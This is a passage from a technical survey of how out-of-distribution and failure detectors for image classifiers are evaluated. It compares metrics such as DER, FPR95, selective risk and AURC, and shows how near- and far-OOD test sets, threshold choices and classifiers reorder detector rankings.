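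Changing how the classifier is trained can have effects of similar size. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images deliberately altered to fool it, raised MSP's DER99 by 15.3 points at the strongest setting reported. Distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, improved KNN by 27.0 points on ResNet-50 but made it 9.0 points worse on the transformer DeiT-B. Zhu and colleagues argue from results like these that researchers who propose a detector should say which classifiers it suits.

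### A separate rate for each kind of mistake

Averly and Chao avoid a single total. They set the threshold $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of the validation images that the classifier gets right, and then report three numbers:

- the share of new-class images with $S(x) > \tau$
- the share of misclassified validation images with $S(x) > \tau$
- an F1 score on altered images of known classes

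The first two measures are false positive rates. If a detector accepts 200 of 500 new-class images and 144 of 240 misclassified validation images, the rates are 40% and 60%.

The F1 score combines precision $P$, here the share of accepted images that the classifier got right, with recall $R$, the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the 1,000 sketches, $P = 320/520 = 61.5\%$ and $R = 320/400 = 80\%$, so $F_1$ is 69.6%.

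The study covers six classifiers, five detectors, eight new-class datasets and four sets of altered images. These are the results for ResNet-50, as percentages. The maximum logit is the classifier's largest output before softmax.

| | Misclassified validation images accepted | New-class images accepted, mean of eight sets | F1 on ImageNet-R | F1 on sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 61.7 | 48.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
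| Maximum logit | 70.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 58.4 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 48.6 | 60.4 | 57.0 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 52.7 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| GradNorm | 89.6 | 46.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 |

MSP detected misclassified ordinary images best on every classifier. It was generally the best on altered images too, though not on sketches with ResNet-50. Averly and Chao found no detector that was clearly best on new classes. MSP seemed to do worse than other detectors on the more accurate classifiers, but it had the lowest FPR with CLIP-ResNet50.

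Altered images are hard because detectors often give similar scores to correctly classified drawings and misclassified photographs, when they should accept the drawings and reject the photographs. MSP separated the two groups much better than Energy did.

The F1 score has a catch that affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Averly and Chao report that the more accurate a classifier is on altered images, the higher the F1 score, and they infer that better generalisation also makes errors easier to spot. But a detector that accepts everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the accuracy $q$, so its score is

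$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

The F1 score from accepting every input rises with the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-R, this baseline is 53.2% for ResNet-50 and 75.5% for CLIP-ResNet50, while MSP scores 69.8% and 80.3%. MSP therefore adds 16.6 points for the weaker classifier but only 4.8 for the stronger one, and most of CLIP's apparent advantage comes from its accuracy. On ImageNet-V2 with ResNet-50, GradNorm scores 82.5%, below the 84.0% for accepting everything. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 classifies no images correctly, so the F1 score is zero however many errors a detector rejects.

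The two false positive rates don't have this problem, because each covers images that the classifier gets wrong and nothing else.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Accepting a wrong answer about a familiar class may cost more or less than accepting an image of an unknown one. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, build this into the measure. They assume that a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from the training distribution and the rest from new classes. An accepted image costs nothing if the classifier is right, $\beta$ if it misclassifies a known class, and $1-\beta$ if the image belongs to a new class. The selective risk is the average cost of the accepted images:

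$$R = \frac{\text{total cost of accepted images}}{\text{number of accepted images}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this is half the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Suppose 1,000 inputs consist of 600 that the classifier gets right, 200 known-class images that it gets wrong and 200 new-class images. Two detectors each accept 540 of the right answers. Detector P also accepts 60 of the misclassified images and 80 of the new-class images, while Q accepts 120 and 40. With equal costs,

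$$R_P = \frac{0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 80}{680} = 10.3\%, \qquad R_Q = \frac{0.5 \times 120 + 0.5 \times 40}{700} = 11.4\%$$

P is better. Q is better if a new-class image is weighted four times as heavily as a misclassified one ($\beta = 0.2$), with a risk of 8.0% against 11.2% for P. Q is also better with equal weights if half of the inputs come from new classes, with a risk of 17.1% against 20.7%. Xia and Bouganis found that which real detector does better also depends on $\alpha$, on $\beta$ and on where the new-class images come from. A user can choose $\beta$ but usually has little idea of $\alpha$.

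They also explain why a detector can get better at finding new classes but worse at preventing mistakes. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used iNaturalist as the new-class data. Energy had a lower FPR than MSP when all ID images counted as positive, but it separated new-class images from correctly classified ones only about as much as MSP did. Its advantage came from giving misclassified ID images scores closer to those of the correctly classified ones, which helps in the conventional evaluation but lets more wrong answers through. Softmax probabilities are the classifier's estimate of which class is right, so a score that moves away from them probably loses some information about errors.

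Their remedy, SIRC, keeps a softmax score $S_1$ and adds a second score $S_2$ that measures how unusual the features are:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the ID average of $S_2$ and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. For an image with an average $S_2$, the exponential is about 0.05 and $C$ follows $S_1$ closely. With an MSP of 0.9, $C$ is about −0.105. If the MSP is still 0.9 but $S_2$ is five standard deviations below average, the exponential is 7.4 and $C$ drops to −0.84, the same as for an image with an average $S_2$ and an MSP of 0.2. $S_2$ therefore has a large effect only when it is far below average. Across their datasets and convolutional networks, they report that SIRC consistently matched or beat MSP, while the existing detectors did not.

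Their mixture leaves out altered images of known classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that this omission is unrealistic for most applications, because changes that don't affect the label can also make a classifier fail. The paper also criticizes the division of failure detection research into four separate fields, each with its own metrics and baselines.

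### The risk-coverage curve

The selective risk depends on the threshold, but the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) doesn't require choosing one. The curve plots the risk against coverage, the share of images accepted so far, as images are accepted one at a time from the highest score to the lowest. A lower AURC is better.

The ten invented images from the beginning make a convenient example. The classifier is right about the ostrich, goldfish, school bus and ice cream and wrong about the other six. If every wrong answer costs 1, the risks in descending order of score are

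$$0,\; 0,\; \tfrac{1}{3},\; \tfrac{1}{4},\; \tfrac{1}{5},\; \tfrac{2}{6},\; \tfrac{3}{7},\; \tfrac{4}{8},\; \tfrac{5}{9},\; \tfrac{6}{10}$$

and their average is 32.0%. A perfect detector would put the four right answers first and get 26.2%. It can't do better, because at full coverage it has to accept all six mistakes.

For a large test set in which the classifier gets a share $e$ wrong, a perfect detector has no risk until coverage reaches $1-e$. Beyond that, the risk at coverage $c$ is $1 - (1-e)/c$, and integrating gives

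$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

A perfect detector has an AURC of 3.1% when the classifier's error rate $e$ is 24%, and 1.2% when it is 15%. A random ordering gives an AURC of $e$. AURC therefore improves when the classifier improves, even if the detector is no better at ranking the classifier's mistakes. This is useful for choosing a classifier and detector together, since the user cares about the final answers, but it is a nuisance for studying detectors. Subtracting the perfect detector's AURC removes part of the effect. AURC also gives all coverages equal weight, including 10%, at which few people would run an image classifier.

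### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, count successes instead of mistakes. Their outlier-aware accuracy (OAA) is

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{p^{ci} + p^{co}}{|\mathcal{D}^{id}| + |\mathcal{D}^{ood}|}$$

where $p^{ci}$ is the number of accepted images with the right class and $p^{co}$ is the number of correct rejections. The denominator is the total number of images.

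For example, a classifier might label 400 of 500 ordinary images and 250 of 500 altered images correctly. A detector accepts 580 of the 650 right answers and rejects 60 of the 100 misclassified ordinary images and 150 of the 250 misclassified altered ones. If all 210 rejections of misclassified images count as correct, OAA is 790/1,000, or 79%. The detector also rejects 70 right answers and accepts 140 wrong ones, so its DER at the same threshold is 21%, and the two measures add up to 100%.

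However, the paper describes $p^{co}$ as *OOD* images with wrong predictions. Taken literally, this description excludes the 60 ordinary images, and OAA falls to 73%. A detector would then get no credit for withholding a wrong answer about an ordinary photograph, just as it gets none in the conventional evaluation.

The paper averages OAA over all thresholds to get mOAA. With a standard ResNet-50, mOAA was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for Energy. MSP also came first with two other training methods. When Wang and colleagues instead required the detectors to reject every altered image, Energy did better than MSP, with an AUROC of 87.0% against 80.5% on ImageNet-R and 68.1% against 64.6% on ImageNet-C. So the order of MSP and Energy reverses here too once correct answers count. But MSP's lead of 0.6 points over Energy in mOAA is small, and it may depend on how the thresholds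 are spaced. An average over evenly spaced scores would differ from one over evenly spaced coverages, and it would also change if someone rescaled the score, which is a problem AUTC has too.

### Thresholds set on training images

These studies all find MSP competitive, but much of its advantage in the DER results comes from using training images to set the threshold. A network tends to be more confident about training images than about new ones, so a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified training images can reject far more than 5% of correctly classified new images.

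On new-class datasets, DER95 and the FPR of Averly and Chao are the same quantity at different thresholds, so the two studies allow a rough check. Here are the averages for ResNet-50 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures:

| New-class images accepted | Threshold from correct validation images (Averly and Chao) | Threshold from correct training images (Zhu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
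| MSP | 42.2% | 20.3% |
| Energy | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| ViM | 51.7% | 31.6% |
| GradNorm | 32.9% | 36.1% |

GradNorm goes from first to last between the two studies. Their test images are probably not identical, but they can't differ much in difficulty, or GradNorm's result would have fallen along with the others. More likely, training raises softmax probabilities and logits on the training images and hardly affects GradNorm's score.

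This is also relevant to the disputed reversal between MSP and GradNorm. In the right-hand column, MSP leads by 15.8 points, close to the 16.55 that Zhu and colleagues report. Setting the threshold on training images would account for most of that lead.

The lower FPR comes with more rejected correct answers. On the validation set, MSP's DER95 with ResNet-50 is 20.4%. The classifier gets about 24% of these images wrong, and MSP accepted 61.7% of those at Averly and Chao's lower threshold, which rejects 5% of correct answers. Even if MSP still accepted that share of wrong answers at the higher threshold, it would have to reject 7% of the correct ones to reach a DER of 20.4%. If its acceptance of wrong answers halved, as it did for new-class images, it would have to reject about 17%.

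The remedy is simple. An evaluator can set the threshold on correctly classified validation images and keep those out of the test.

### Comparing one classifier with another

When the labels depend on the classifier, part of any difference between two classifiers comes from the labels. On images of known classes, with accuracy $q$ and with $r$ and $w$ for the shares of right and wrong answers that the detector accepts,

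$$\text{DER} = q(1-r) + (1-q)w$$

With the detector's behaviour fixed at $r = 95\%$ and $w = 60\%$, a classifier with 76% accuracy has a DER of 18.2%, and one with 85% accuracy has a DER of 13.3%. The DER falls because the more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, even though the detector is no better at catching them.

Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate classifiers tend to have a lower DER99, and that ViT-L16, the most accurate, had the lowest. This arithmetic must explain some of that trend, since half of their test sets show known classes. It can't explain all of it, because MSP and ViM both had a higher DER99 with the small transformer ViT-T16 than with ResNet-101, which is less accurate.

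A useful baseline is the score of a detector that accepts everything, which on known classes is the classifier's error rate, about 24% for ResNet-50 on the validation set. MSP's DER99 of 18.8% is a real improvement on this, Energy's 22.8% is a slight one, and GradNorm's 25.6% is worse than having no detector.

Even two detectors on the same network may be scored against different labels. Averly and Chao left ReAct out of their study because it caps activations, which can change the classifier's predictions and therefore which images the detector should reject.

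*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) offers a measure of image difficulty that doesn't depend on the classifier. It grades distorted images by how far human performance on them falls below human performance on undistorted ones, and sorts the distortions into four groups by that grade. An evaluator could compare two classifiers on images from the same group, so that both are tested on images of the same difficulty for people. The grade can be used to organise a test of failure detection but not to supply the labels, because it doesn't show whether a given classifier's answer is right.

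### Changing the mix of test images

A pooled rate such as DER also depends on which datasets go into the pool. For ResNet-50, the DER95 results of Zhu and colleagues split as follows:

| DER95 | Four new-class sets | Four known-class sets | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 20.3% | 24.0% | 22.1% |
| ReAct | 15.5% | 26.3% | 20.9% |

ReAct wins overall because new classes make up half of the average. If their weight fell below about a third, MSP would win. A deployed classifier might well see nine photographs of known classes for every one of a new class, and at that weight MSP does better, with 23.6% to ReAct's 25.2%. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of four sets of each kind, which was not based on any real application.

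Selective risk, AURC and outlier-aware accuracy depend on the mix for the same reason. Separate rates are more useful because readers can weight them to match the images a system receives.

### When the new classes are what someone wants

None of these measures can replace a test of new-class detection. Suppose a biologist runs a classifier over 10,000 photographs to find species it wasn't trained on, and she reviews the photographs that a detector rejects. Of the 10,000, 100 show new species, and the classifier gets 76% of the other 9,900 right. A perfect failure detector rejects the 100 photographs of new species and the 2,376 misclassified photographs of known ones. Its DER is zero, but only 4% of the photographs she reviews show new species. A perfect new-class detector rejects only the 100 she wants, but its DER is 23.8% because it accepts the 2,376 misclassified photographs.

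Xia and Bouganis remark that their setting doesn't require telling misclassified images from images of new classes, since the system should reject both. The biologist, however, needs to tell them apart. For her, it is an advantage that Energy scores misclassified images like correctly classified ones, and she would do better to choose a detector by its FPR95, counting every photograph of a known species as ID.

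## How near-OOD and far-OOD test sets change the ranking of methods

Researchers call OOD data near if it is hard to tell from ID data, and far if it is easy. A detector that does well on one kind can do badly on the other, so the choice of OOD test images affects which detector has the lowest FPR95. For example, if a biologist hopes to find species closely related to ones her classifier knows, a low FPR95 on photographs of wallpaper is little evidence that a detector will work for her.

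### Two ways to draw the line

OpenOOD v1.5 defines a near group and a far group of OOD datasets for each ID dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD datasets by content. The near group contains small photographs of objects, from Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset. The far group contains images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the test datasets by how well existing detectors did on each. The datasets would be hard to divide by meaning, because almost any object resembles one of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 varied classes. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K. NINCO is much smaller, and Bitterwolf and colleagues checked it by hand.

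The second method is circular. On ImageNet, near-OOD images are harder to detect by construction, so their difficulty isn't a discovery about detectors. On CIFAR, the claim that near-OOD images are harder to detect can be tested, and it is false for some detectors. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, nine of the 20 post-hoc detectors had a higher average AUROC on the near group than on the far group (80.3% against 77.8% for MSP), although a few of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

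Difficulty also depends on the classifier. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on both Textures, which OpenOOD groups as far-OOD, and NINCO, which it groups as near-OOD. On ResNet-50, the best of 21 detectors had an AUROC of 91.2% on Textures and 86.5% on NINCO, which agrees with that grouping. On EVA02-L, the best results were 94.1% on Textures and 96.7% on NINCO. Textures was harder than NINCO on six of the eight classifiers, so regrouping the datasets by difficulty on these classifiers might well swap them.

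Labelling errors can make a dataset look near as well. About a quarter of the Textures images contain known objects, and on the cleaned sample the best AUROC with EVA02-L rises to 98.3%. SSB-easy, the companion of SSB-hard, is an even clearer case. EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 30.0% on the full set, much worse than its 16.9% on NINCO, but only 7.3% on the cleaned sample. (That sample has just 151 images, though the gap is far too large to blame on its size.)

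OpenOOD's near and far groups are still useful. They show which datasets were hard for detectors in 2023, and that the four-set benchmark has no designated near-OOD set. Two of its sets, iNaturalist and Textures, are in OpenOOD's far group for ImageNet. The other two, SUN and Places, are in neither ImageNet group, but Zhang and colleagues put Places in the far group for CIFAR. Most of the other OOD datasets in the literature are also far-OOD by OpenOOD's grouping.

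### Six detectors on one ResNet-50

The table shows the average AUROC for the near-OOD and far-OOD groups in the OpenOOD v1.5 results for ImageNet-1K, all with the same ResNet-50. The GEN figures come from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), which uses the same network and benchmark and reports the same figures for MSP and ReAct as OpenOOD v1.5.

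| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| GEN | 76.85% | 89.77% |
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 90.18% |

ASH and ReAct come first and second in both columns, but the other four methods change rank. ViM and KNN beat the MSP baseline by 7.5 and 5.0 points on the far sets but are 3.9 and 4.9 points worse than it on the near sets.

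Zhang and colleagues find that near-OOD and far-OOD results tend to improve together across methods, but near-OOD results improve more slowly. For example, ASH improves on MSP's AUROC by 10.5 points on the far-OOD sets and 2.2 points on the near-OOD sets. One reason they suggest is that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors on far-OOD data.

FPR95 gives a slightly different picture. The 2023 paper reports it for four of the six detectors, with ASH-S, the variant of ASH that scales up the activations it keeps:

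| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASH-S | 62.0% | 16.9% |
| GEN | 65.3% | 35.6% |
| MSP | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 26.3% |

ReAct ranks second on the far-OOD sets but last on the near-OOD sets. It trails MSP by only about one point on the near sets, so its last place there matters less than the loss of its 25-point lead on the far sets. ReAct also has a better near-OOD AUROC than MSP, but a worse FPR95.

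Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats the others across benchmarks. KNN has the best near-OOD AUROC of all the post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, but ranks last of the six on ImageNet's near group. ASH ranks first on ImageNet, yet its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is only 75.3%, almost 13 points below MSP.

### What one more dataset does to an average

OpenOOD's two groups cover five datasets, so the average over all five is two fifths of the near-OOD result plus three fifths of the far-OOD result. For GEN and ViM this gives

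$$\text{GEN: } \frac{2 \times 76.85 + 3 \times 89.77}{5} = 84.60, \qquad \text{ViM: } \frac{2 \times 72.08 + 3 \times 92.68}{5} = 84.44$$

GEN is ahead, but its five results add up to only 0.8 points more than ViM's. GEN leads by a combined 9.5 points on the two near sets, so it must lead by at least 4.8 points on one of them, and dropping that dataset would put ViM first. Adding a sixth dataset on which ViM beats GEN by more than 0.8 points would also put ViM first. Another far set could do this, since ViM's average lead on the three far sets is 2.9 points.

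Far sets tend to dominate an average FPR95 because detectors differ more on them. In the 2023 paper, the FPR95 of nine detectors on ResNet-50 ranges from 59.8% to 68.6% on near-OOD sets, a spread of about 9 points, and from 16.5% to 51.5% on far-OOD sets, a spread of 35. MSP beats ReAct by a total of 2.2 points on the two near sets. Adding one far set on which ReAct leads by a typical 25 points would give ReAct the better average, even though two of the three sets would be near-OOD.

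### From 1.2% to 65.0% with the same classifier

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 15 OOD test sets on EVA02-L. For each set they report the best FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieved. These are nine of the results:

| Test set | Best FPR95 | Best detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
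| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Places | 25.3% | NNGuide |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | ViM |
| Species | 40.2% | Mahalanobis |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

NECO is another feature-based detector, and ImageNet-OOD is a set of ImageNet-21K images from which Yang and colleagues removed known objects.

Five detectors have the lowest FPR95 on at least one test set. Some lead on both easy and hard sets. ViM is best on iNaturalist and SSB-hard, and Mahalanobis++ is best on OpenImage-O and Fi-ImageNet-1k. Some of the wins are narrow. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, eight of the 21 detectors have an FPR95 between 65.0% and 67.2%, which is too close to rank them reliably with 655 images.

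Which datasets are hardest also depends on the metric. Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest by FPR95, 16.8 points above the next set, IN1k-OOD. By AUROC, IN1k-OOD is slightly harder, at 83.3% against 84.2% for Fi-ImageNet-1k.

The two sets in OpenOOD's near group can also rank classifiers differently. EVA02-L beats DINOv3-7B by 18.3 points on SSB-hard but only 1.2 points on NINCO. ConvNeXt-B, in a version also trained on ImageNet-21K, beats DINOv3-7B by 4.5 points on SSB-hard but trails it by 8.2 on NINCO. SSB-hard's categories come from ImageNet-21K, and EVA02-L and ConvNeXt-B may have benefited from training on its labels, which DINOv3-7B did not do. This can't fully explain the results, because most of NINCO's classes also overlap with ImageNet-21K.

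### Test images from ImageNet's own errors

Fi-ImageNet-1k started with the 2,597 validation images that ReImageNet could not assign to any class. The ReImageNet annotators had marked 474 of them as belonging to no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had two trained annotators judge every image independently. Next to each image, the annotators saw

- a description written by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
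- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked as most similar
- the classes that people often confuse with the original label

An image counted as OOD only if it showed something from an identifiable class outside ImageNet and contained no visible object from an ImageNet class. If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and the image was excluded unless all three agreed.

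The 655 images that passed cover 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Others show a tayra labelled as a weasel, a concert tuba labelled as a French horn and a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. In 358 of the images, the object is a close relative of the original class. In the rest, the object is less closely related to its label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

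This way of finding images selects difficult ones, because people had already accepted each image under the wrong class when ImageNet was built. EVA02-L's FPR95 of 65.0% is therefore closer to an estimate of how often it lets through new objects that a person has already mistaken for a known class, rather than new objects in general.

The annotators also left out 980 images because they could not settle on a label, and it is unclear whether this made the set easier or harder. It made the set easier if those images were unclear because they looked so much like an ImageNet class, but harder if they were merely blurred or cluttered, since many detectors would probably have rejected them.

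ImageNet's training images went through the same collection process as its validation images, so they probably also include tayras labelled as weasels. A classifier trained on such images learns to label tayras as weasels, and a new photograph of a tayra resembles its training data. Zhang and colleagues formally define OOD data by image and label together, so a tayra labelled "tayra" is OOD because that pair never occurs in ImageNet. But a detector receives only the image, and similar images may well occur in the training set. Searching that set for the 522 classes would show how serious this problem is.

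However, it is possible to tell the images apart. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which, like CLIP, compare an image with class names. The NegLabel detector adds a list of names from outside ImageNet and scores each image by the share of its total similarity that comes from the ImageNet names. When the list contained the correct names of all 522 classes, FPR95 averaged 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. No real system would have that list, but the result shows that the models' features separate most of these objects from the ImageNet classes.

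The same experiment gives an unusually clean example of a near-far reversal, because nothing changes except the list of names. One list came from WordNet and contained the words least similar to the ImageNet classes. The other came from GPT-5.4, which supplied 20 easily confused neighbours for each class. These are the average FPR95 values over the eight models:

| Test set | Distant names from WordNet | Neighbouring names from GPT-5.4 |
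| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% |

A researcher who tested only on iNaturalist and Places would have discarded the second list. Combining the lists gives an FPR95 of 5.2% on iNaturalist and 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. This is a good compromise, though the WordNet list alone still does better on iNaturalist.

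### How the classifier changes the order

A ranking of detectors on one network may not hold on another. Here is the FPR95 of eight detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k with four of the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. SwinV2-B is a transformer, and DINOv2-g is an earlier, smaller model from the same family as DINOv3-7B.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | DINOv2-g | DINOv3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
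| MSP | 85.8% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| GEN | 86.3% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| ReAct | 96.9% | 75.7% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| ASH-S | 86.4% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 94.2% |
| KNN | 91.5% | 85.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 76.5% | 70.1% | 74.8% |

ReAct is the worst of the eight methods on ResNet-50 and the best on SwinV2-B and DINOv3-7B. ViM is the best on DINOv2-g and in the middle or lower on the others. ASH-S does no better than chance (an FPR95 of 95%) on SwinV2-B and DINOv2-g. Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar in their own tests, where ASH and ReAct led on ResNet-50 but did much worse on two transformers. They suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on those networks.

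Mahalanobis++ differs from Mahalanobis only in that it normalises the features. Normalisation lowers FPR95 by 18.2 points on DINOv3-7B and by about 8 or 9 points on ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B, but makes no real difference on DINOv2-g. This is consistent with what Müller and Hein (2025) observed, that the problem normalisation corrects affects only some networks.

Mahalanobis++ and its close variants come closest to a safe choice on this test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 classifiers, and a detector from the Mahalanobis family had the lowest FPR95 on 24 of them. On 18 of those 24, it was relative Mahalanobis++, which compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole. But this ranking comes from one hard dataset, and the best detector's lead over the second-best is often small.

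Classifiers with the same architecture can also give very different FPR95. SCALE, a successor to ASH that multiplies all of an image's activations by one factor without setting any to zero, averaged 16.5% FPR95 on OpenOOD's three far sets in the 2023 paper. That test used torchvision's ResNet-50. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including SCALE, on a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe. Even with the best detector chosen for each dataset, FPR95 averaged 36.7% on the same three sets.

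Changing the number of training classes can also reorder detectors. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports results on SSB-hard for a classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes. MSP had an FPR95 of 58.3%, slightly better than GEN (58.6%), ViM (59.1%) and ReAct (60.6%). ASH, which had led on the near sets with all 1,000 classes, was clearly worse at 65.2%.

The strongest existing method to compare a new detector against therefore depends on the network. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) proposes a variant of SCALE. SCALE sets each image's scaling factor by comparing the sum of all its activations with the sum of those above a fixed percentile. AdaSCALE varies the percentile according to how likely the image seems to be OOD. The paper names SCALE as the strongest existing detector on ResNet-50, but OptFS as the strongest on average over eight architectures.

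### A benchmark from food sorting

Nearly all of these results use photographs from the web. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead uses images from an industrial sorting machine. Objects such as grains, nuts and sweets fall past a camera one by one in front of a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, and each image shows a different physical object. Contamination between classes should be very low because the machine handled one class at a time and the researchers cleaned it between runs.

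There are four classification tasks, from seven kinds of almond product to 324 kinds of food. The OOD images come in four grades. Near images show foods outside the task, and far images show non-food objects such as glass and stones. The "extreme" grade uses images from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures, and the synthetic grade imitates faults such as a failed camera. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc detectors and averaged over the four tasks and two network architectures. Here is the FPR95 of seven of them:

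| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gram | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 26.9% |
| KNN | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| ATS | 66.3% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 13.1% | 32.3% |
| GEN | 57.3% | 46.3% | 48.2% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| ASH-S | 62.5% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 56.2% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% | 62.3% |

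Gram checks for unusual correlations between the activations in a network's intermediate layers. ATS also uses intermediate layers, but to choose a separate softmax temperature for each image.

Gram has the lowest FPR95 of all 22 detectors on every grade. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it was one of the worst, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%, more than 14 points below MSP. ViM and KNN also move from the bottom of the six detectors on ImageNet's near-OOD group to the top here. Distances between features can therefore be useful for near-OOD images, so the low rankings on ImageNet must have another explanation.

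Krumpl and colleagues think that uniform images of single objects produce more orderly features, which favours detectors that use those features. They add that researchers often developed methods such as ASH and SCALE on ImageNet itself. Both explanations are plausible. The first would mean that users should choose a detector by the type of image, and the second would mean that part of ASH's lead on ImageNet comes from years of design choices guided by ImageNet results.

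The ranking of ATS and GEN also depends on which grades go into the average. Over all four grades, ATS's average FPR95 is 18 points lower than GEN's. Over the near and far grades alone, GEN is better, with 51.8% against 57.6%. The four-grade average also includes landscapes and faulty images, which ATS is better at rejecting, but rejecting those may not be what a food processor needs most.

Inputs that differ more in meaning from the training data also aren't always easier to detect. In the almond task, Gram accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, which people might also find hard to distinguish from some almond products. But it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which count as far-OOD because they aren't food. An average over the whole far grade doesn't show these failures.

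### What hard test sets can and can't show

The best reason to use hard test sets is that strong classifiers already reach such low FPR95 on easy ones that there is little difference left to measure. In the 2026 comparison, the best FPR95 for seven of the eight classifiers is between 0.8% and 1.7% on iNaturalist, but between 16.9% and 32.0% on NINCO.

A test set is most informative when detectors neither solve it nor fail on most of it, so a harder set does not always separate methods better. With the older ResNet-50, far-OOD sets spread the detectors out much more than near-OOD sets did. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the seven strong classifiers fall between 64.4% and 73.3%, a narrower range than on NINCO. The most informative set also changes as classifiers improve.

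Hard sets also have more disputable labels, because the closer an OOD class is to a known one, the more often an image could reasonably belong to either. ReImageNet had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a known object in 197 of them (42%). SSB-hard also has many disputable labels, though it is part of a standard benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 of its images and kept only 208 in their cleaned sample. With EVA02-L, the best FPR95 is 33.1% on the full set and 24.0% on the cleaned sample, so label errors account for some of the apparent weakness of detectors on near-OOD images.

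Whether near-OOD or far-OOD results matter more depends on the inputs a deployed system will receive and the harm they can do. A wheat sorting line probably receives more stones and bits of plastic than rare varieties of wheat, and a piece of glass in the flour does more harm than the wrong variety, so far-OOD results matter more there, even if they look unimpressive in a paper. Near-OOD results matter more for the biologist, because most of the new species she is looking for will resemble known ones. Krumpl and colleagues split the OOD data into grades partly because requirements differ between uses like these.

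### Averages, worst cases and separate results

An average over datasets is an assumption about what a system will meet. With ID as the positive class, the threshold is the same for every OOD dataset. If a share $w_d$ of the OOD inputs resembles dataset $d$, the FPR95 on the whole stream is therefore

$$\text{FPR95} = \sum_d w_d \, \text{FPR95}_d$$

A plain average over OpenOOD's five datasets sets every $w_d$ to 20%. Since two of the datasets are near-OOD and three are far-OOD, this amounts to assuming that 40% of OOD inputs are near-OOD. That figure comes from the number of datasets of each type, not from an estimate of how common near-OOD inputs are in practice.

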